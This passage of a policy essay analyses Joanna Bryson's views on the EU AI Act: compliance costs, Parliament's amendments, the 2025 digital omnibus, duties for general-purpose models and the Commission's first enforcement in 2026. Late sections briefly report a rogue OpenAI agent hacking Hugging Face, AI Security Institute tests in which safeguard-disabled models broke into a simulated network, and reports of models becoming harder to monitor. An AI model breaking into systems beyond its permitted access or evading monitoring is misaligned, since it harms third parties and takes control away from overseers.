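| Human oversight | Deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year | 3–5% a year |
| New quality management system, if the provider has none | Provider | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | 114–194%, then 42% a year |

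A provider that already has a quality system would pay at most €14,500, even with an outside assessment. Each deployer would pay about €25,000 to €40,000 over five years for oversight, so oversight would account for most of the spending on a widely sold product. A provider without a quality system could spend more on building one than on the project, but could reuse it for later products.

The Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson describe as an American lobbyist, published far higher cost estimates in 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, its analyst Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent, and that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profits.

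CEPS replied that the Center had misused its study. The Center had apparently reached €31 billion by applying a compliance cost of 17 per cent to all spending on AI, but the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study put at 10 per cent. Correcting this alone reduces the total to about €3.1 billion. The 17 per cent is also the cost for a company that does none of the required work already, whereas any competent developer tests for accuracy.

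The reply is convincing on the €31 billion but less so on the €400,000. The highest estimate for a new quality system plus a year's maintenance is €401,400, so the Center's figure is a fair maximum for a firm starting from nothing, but Mueller was wrong to present it as what a typical smaller firm might face. Haataja and Bryson's figure of €6,000 to €7,000 leaves out the quality system. They point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had excluded some of the study's costs.

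Bryson recalls the dispute differently in her chapter in Raue and colleagues. She writes that the think tank claimed a cost of about two million euros per company per year, while Haataja calculated between 80,000 and 200,000. Mueller's announcement gives no figure near two million for a single company, and the 2022 article gives none as high as 80,000. The range she reports might apply to a firm that has several systems or needs to build a quality system, but she doesn't show how Haataja reached it.

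Nobody has yet measured what the high-risk duties cost, because they don't apply yet. The best recent evidence comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on a workshop and 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups. Empion, a German recruitment company, said documentation had always been part of excellent engineering practice, which is Bryson's argument almost word for word. N26, an online bank, reported an overlap of about 90 per cent between the Act's conformity assessment and existing German banking rules. Tiplu, which makes medical software, said that separate assessments under the Act and the medical device rules would be extremely burdensome.

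The overlap supports both sides. If a bank already does 90 per cent of the work, complying with the Act should cost it little, as CEPS assumed, unless it has to document the same work twice in different formats. Fifteen interviews can't show how common either case is, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. Still, the interviews suggest that much of the avoidable cost comes from duplication between laws, which the 2021 estimates largely missed.

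### Parliament's additions

After Parliament's committees agreed on their version in May 2023, Haataja and Bryson welcomed much of it, including a right for people to complain to the authorities. They called this right "long awaited by many (including us)", although they had defended its absence a year earlier. They objected strongly to three other additions and suspected that Parliament was asking for too much so it could bargain later.

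The first would require a deployer to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. An employer with a hiring tool would also have to consult representatives of the people affected and notify the authorities. Haataja and Bryson replied that hiring changes lives with or without AI, so a duty that applies only to software encourages employers to pretend that their software isn't intelligent. They had heard that AI helped personnel departments find candidates they used to overlook, but nobody would say so on the record.

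The case for the assessment is that a provider can't foresee every use of its product. Software also repeats its mistakes, so if a hundred employers use the same faulty tool, it can reject the same applicant a hundred times, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms only the people that recruiter sees.

Article 27 kept the rights assessment but required it of fewer deployers. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must notify the authorities of the result but need not consult anyone. Bryson's chapter suggests that rights assessments in hiring survived, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to do one.

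The second addition was environmental reporting by providers of high-risk systems. Haataja and Bryson wrote that nothing matters more than sustainability, but that whether a product has to be green shouldn't depend on whether it uses AI. Bryson later added that video streaming accounts for most of the cost of data centres. A general law on data centres would cover both streaming and AI.

It would, however, miss some of what interests Bryson's colleague Lynn Kaack. In a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Kaack and colleagues distinguished the emissions from computing, the effects of what people use AI for, and AI's wider effects on the economy. A model that helps an oil company find new fields may do far more damage through the oil than through its electricity use. This is a good reason to study AI separately, but it does little to support Parliament's proposal, since a hiring tool's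 energy figures don't measure such effects. The final Act mostly matches Bryson's position. It leaves energy use in high-risk systems to technical standards and voluntary codes, and sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

Haataja and Bryson found the third addition "almost incomprehensible". A system on the high-risk list would escape the duties if its provider judged that it posed no "significant risk". The provider would send the authorities a one-page notice, and they would have three months to object. Haataja and Bryson feared that reluctant companies would exploit this and that the authorities would lack the staff to check. This objection is in slight tension with their wish for companies to assess their own risks, but they wanted self-assessment to add duties to a fixed minimum, while Parliament would have let companies go below it.

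Without an exemption, the list would cover harmless tools. A program that only converts CVs into a common format, for example, is used in recruitment but makes no decisions about applicants. Article 6(3) therefore exempts systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improve work a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal traits cannot be exempt. Providers that claim the exemption no longer have to wait for the authorities to object, because the 2024 text requires them only to document their reasoning and register the system. The exemption is narrower than the one Haataja and Bryson criticised, but the authorities have less chance to stop an unjustified claim before the product is on sale.

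### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that forecast also covers changes to data protection and cookie rules. Parliament approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

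One reason for postponing the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 was the lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Haataja and Bryson wrote in 2022 that missing standards were no excuse for neglecting documentation. They were right about good practice, but a company that builds a costly quality system before the standard exists may have to rebuild it.

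The omnibus also removed overlapping rules for machinery, which addresses the kind of duplication that Hacker and colleagues heard about. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. That seems fair for the high-risk duties, most of which will return in 2027 largely unchanged.

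The omnibus gives smaller companies some lasting relief by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized firms and those just above that size, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises. This makes the Act cheaper to comply with, as Bryson wanted, but it ties the relief to company size, and she has long warned that small companies can do a lot of harm. A start-up with 20 employees can use the simpler documents even if its hiring tool screens 40 million people.

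## General-purpose models and who answers for them

A start-up whose hiring tool screens 40 million people probably built it by adapting a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, that a much larger company had trained on a vast amount of text. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for such models, because it sorted AI by use and these models have no single use.

Bryson has taken a position on general-purpose models in her spring 2023 article with Haataja, in her advice to the negotiators that November, and in her 2025 chapter. All three start from the idea that uses matter more than technology, but they differ on how much the law should require of the company that trains the model.

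### One hiring tool under three texts

Suppose a developer trains a general model, a software firm adapts it to rank job applicants, and an employer buys the finished tool. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so somebody has to test and document the tool.

| | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | High-risk requirements, unless it rules out all high-risk uses | Risk management, data checks, testing, documentation, registration | Documentation and a copyright policy; above 10^25 operations, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
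| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Employer | Follows instructions, oversees and monitors the tool | Also assesses effects on rights and consults workers | Follows instructions, oversees and monitors the tool, tells applicants |

The Council demanded the most from the developer. Haataja and Bryson say its text classed a general-purpose system as high-risk if anyone could use it for a high-risk purpose, which would cover every truly general system. They omit an exception for developers that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. A developer could have avoided these duties with one sentence in its terms of use, and the software firm would then have had no permission to build its hiring tool.

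Under Parliament's text, whoever made a general system part of a high-risk one became the provider of the high-risk system. Haataja and Bryson preferred this because they thought the risks of general systems were "specific to their applications". They expected competition to make developers of general systems helpful, since software firms would choose the model that was easiest to audit.

Article 25 of the final Act mostly follows Parliament. The software firm is the provider. Under Article 53, the developer must tell the firm what the model can and can't do, how to build it into a product and, in outline, where the training data came from. The firm has no right to see the data itself.

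A firm that adapts a model can also become a model provider in its own right. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the bar is 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token, or word fragment, that the model processes. Adapting a model of 100 billion parameters with 200,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take

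6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^5 × 10^3) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations,

which is about 80,000 times too few. For firms that don't know the original figure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed bars of a third of 10^25 for the most powerful models and a third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower bar is almost 300 times what this firm used.

### Bryson's three statements

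In spring 2023, Haataja and Bryson also welcomed the duties that Parliament wanted for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to manage risks, check their data, have their models evaluated and write extensive documentation. If a model generated text or images, the developer would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

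Haataja and Bryson called this approach "transparency-centred", but Parliament's Article 28b also required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before anyone had chosen an application. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that the risks come from applications. Haataja and Bryson did not object to the article's energy efficiency requirement, although a few pages earlier they had rejected environmental reporting for high-risk systems.

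By November, Bryson wanted much less. She advised the negotiators to require high-risk clearance only for models used in high-risk systems. A model would need clearance if it was used in a hiring tool, but not if people used it only to write poems. She argued that the most powerful models were so expensive that companies would build them only for governments or for customers who needed compliant components anyway. This was already wrong, because OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions to consumers since February.

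Bryson also advised, "Don't worry about GPAI (General Purpose AI)." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI do what people intend, but she said the only real alignment problem was the one governments always face, keeping people's interests close enough for everyone to flourish together.

In her chapter in Raue and colleagues' book, Bryson writes that worries about general-purpose and generative AI "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023". She also mocks the claim that nobody had thought of a system like ChatGPT, asking whether the people making it had never seen *Star Trek*. The Council adopted its rules for general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, so the drafting must have begun well before 2023. This supports her view that people had already thought of such systems, but weakens her claim that the worries were forced into the Act in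 2023. The separate tier for the most powerful models did come out of that year's negotiations.

Bryson nevertheless accepts the result, because the heavy costs fall only on very large companies. She calls limiting the rest of the Act to such companies "terrifyingly wrong", citing Clearview AI, a small company whose face recognition software can do a lot of harm. The exception for generative AI makes sense if only very large companies can afford to train the dangerous models.

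Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has the extra duties, whatever its size. Developers below that line must still provide documentation and respect copyright, with some exemptions for open models. In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* counted at most two private developers above the line, OpenAI and perhaps Inflection, so Bryson's description fitted at the time. It will fit less well as chips get cheaper and smaller companies can afford to cross the line.

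### The moat argument

In business, a moat is whatever keeps rivals out of a profitable market. Bryson takes the word from a Google document, leaked in 2023, which argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that free, open models would overtake both companies. Regulation could provide one, because the paperwork for a model costs a small developer almost as much as it costs a large developer.

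In November 2023 Bryson applied this argument to the talks in the G7 and the OECD. She thought American companies would accept some limits on expensive new models to slow their competitors and keep regulators away from the profitable parts of their business. In the 2025 chapter she extends the argument to the AI Act. She writes that the big companies were "most likely" trying to build moats against competitors, and that they deserve their extra costs for having forced the subject on legislators.

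The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for models, estimated what Parliament's Article 28b would cost. The middle column is the sum of the group's figures for internal tests, outside tests, documentation and quality management.

| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
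| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, but the cost of compliance less than doubles. This fits the moat argument, although at these sizes the cost is too small to stop anyone. It would matter to a start-up that spent €5 million on a model and faced the same €0.82 million, because compliance would add 16 per cent to its costs. Parliament's text had no minimum size to protect such a start-up. The figures therefore support the final Act's threshold better than they support Article 28b.

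These estimates are also rough. The Future Society assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first outside test, which both raise the estimated cost of compliance. But it also assumed that developers buy all their chips, and the share would be higher for a developer that rents them.

The moat argument is weaker as an account of what companies wanted. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that its general models were not high-risk in themselves. Haataja and Bryson were arguing something close to this that spring. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators in May 2023 to license the most powerful models, so the company was friendlier to regulation in Washington than in Brussels. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European challengers that trained their own models, also opposed binding rules. By the end of 2023,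 The Future Society notes, the negotiators were discussing self-regulation. The Future Society lists start-ups and smaller businesses among those who objected to exempting general-purpose models, which is understandable if they build on other companies' models and are harmed by the flaws in them.

The European challengers' opposition suggests that Bryson was right to worry about the effect on smaller developers. But OpenAI's lobbying is evidence against her claim that the large companies forced these rules on the EU. Those companies had more to gain from a law that regulated the firms using models rather than the models themselves.

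### Flaws that only the developer can repair

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises this kind of arrangement. It finds that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee was describing the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the hiring tool raises the same problem.

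If the software firm discovers that its tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, it can adjust the tool and test it again. But it can't look through the developer's training data for the cause, and the developer's next update may undo the correction. Other hiring firms that use the model may have the same problem without knowing it.

Bryson's own research is good evidence that developers put such flaws into a model before anyone decides to use it for a purpose such as hiring. In 2017 she, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan published a paper in *Science* showing that AI trained on ordinary language picks up human biases from it.

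Her comparison with a bridge, whose builder must check the concrete, also supports duties for model developers. A builder can crush a sample of concrete and learn how the rest will behave, but a software firm that has tried a thousand questions on a model may still be surprised by its next answer. If the concrete was bad, its manufacturer also has to answer for it. Applied consistently, product law would give duties to both the software firm and the model's developer, roughly as the final Act does.

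Haataja and Bryson's hope that competition would discipline developers is reasonable for flaws that customers notice, but less so when a model harms someone who never bought it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in July 2026. Jahangir notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. At that stage there is no deployer and no high-risk system, so Bryson's November 2023 rule would have placed no obligations on the developer.

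The models' capabilities have also changed since she called their value unproven. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The public versions have safeguards, but those also depend on the developer. Bryson's advice not to worry was defensible for a hiring tool, where the use largely determines the harm, but it is now hard to defend for models that can break into a network without human help.

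Bryson spoke about generative AI again at Max Planck Law in September 2026. The announcement says that AI systems express "capital and existing human culture, not personality" and that careless use has created dependencies that transfer power. It doesn't mention the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### The code of practice and the first enforcement

The Act's duties for models are short and general, so the Commission had experts draw up a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, which saves them paperwork. Others have to prove it another way. Meta refused to sign that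 July, another sign that not all large companies wanted these rules.

The Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring the duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The most advanced developers must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission is now enforcing the rules that Bryson thought didn't belong in the Act, more than a year before the postponed high-risk duties she cared about begin.

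The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel through which firms that build on a model can report problems. The hiring firm can use it if the developer ignores its complaint about foreign-sounding names.

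On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told providers to fix their problems and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Recalls are a standard remedy in product law, so here the Commission treats models much as Bryson wants the law to treat all software. A recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but would do little about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

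According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society and others, who want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

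Checking them takes people who understand the models. By Stan's count, the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. In her 2025 chapter, Bryson already worried about whom the Commission was hiring for oversight and saw no sign that it had searched worldwide for talent. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.
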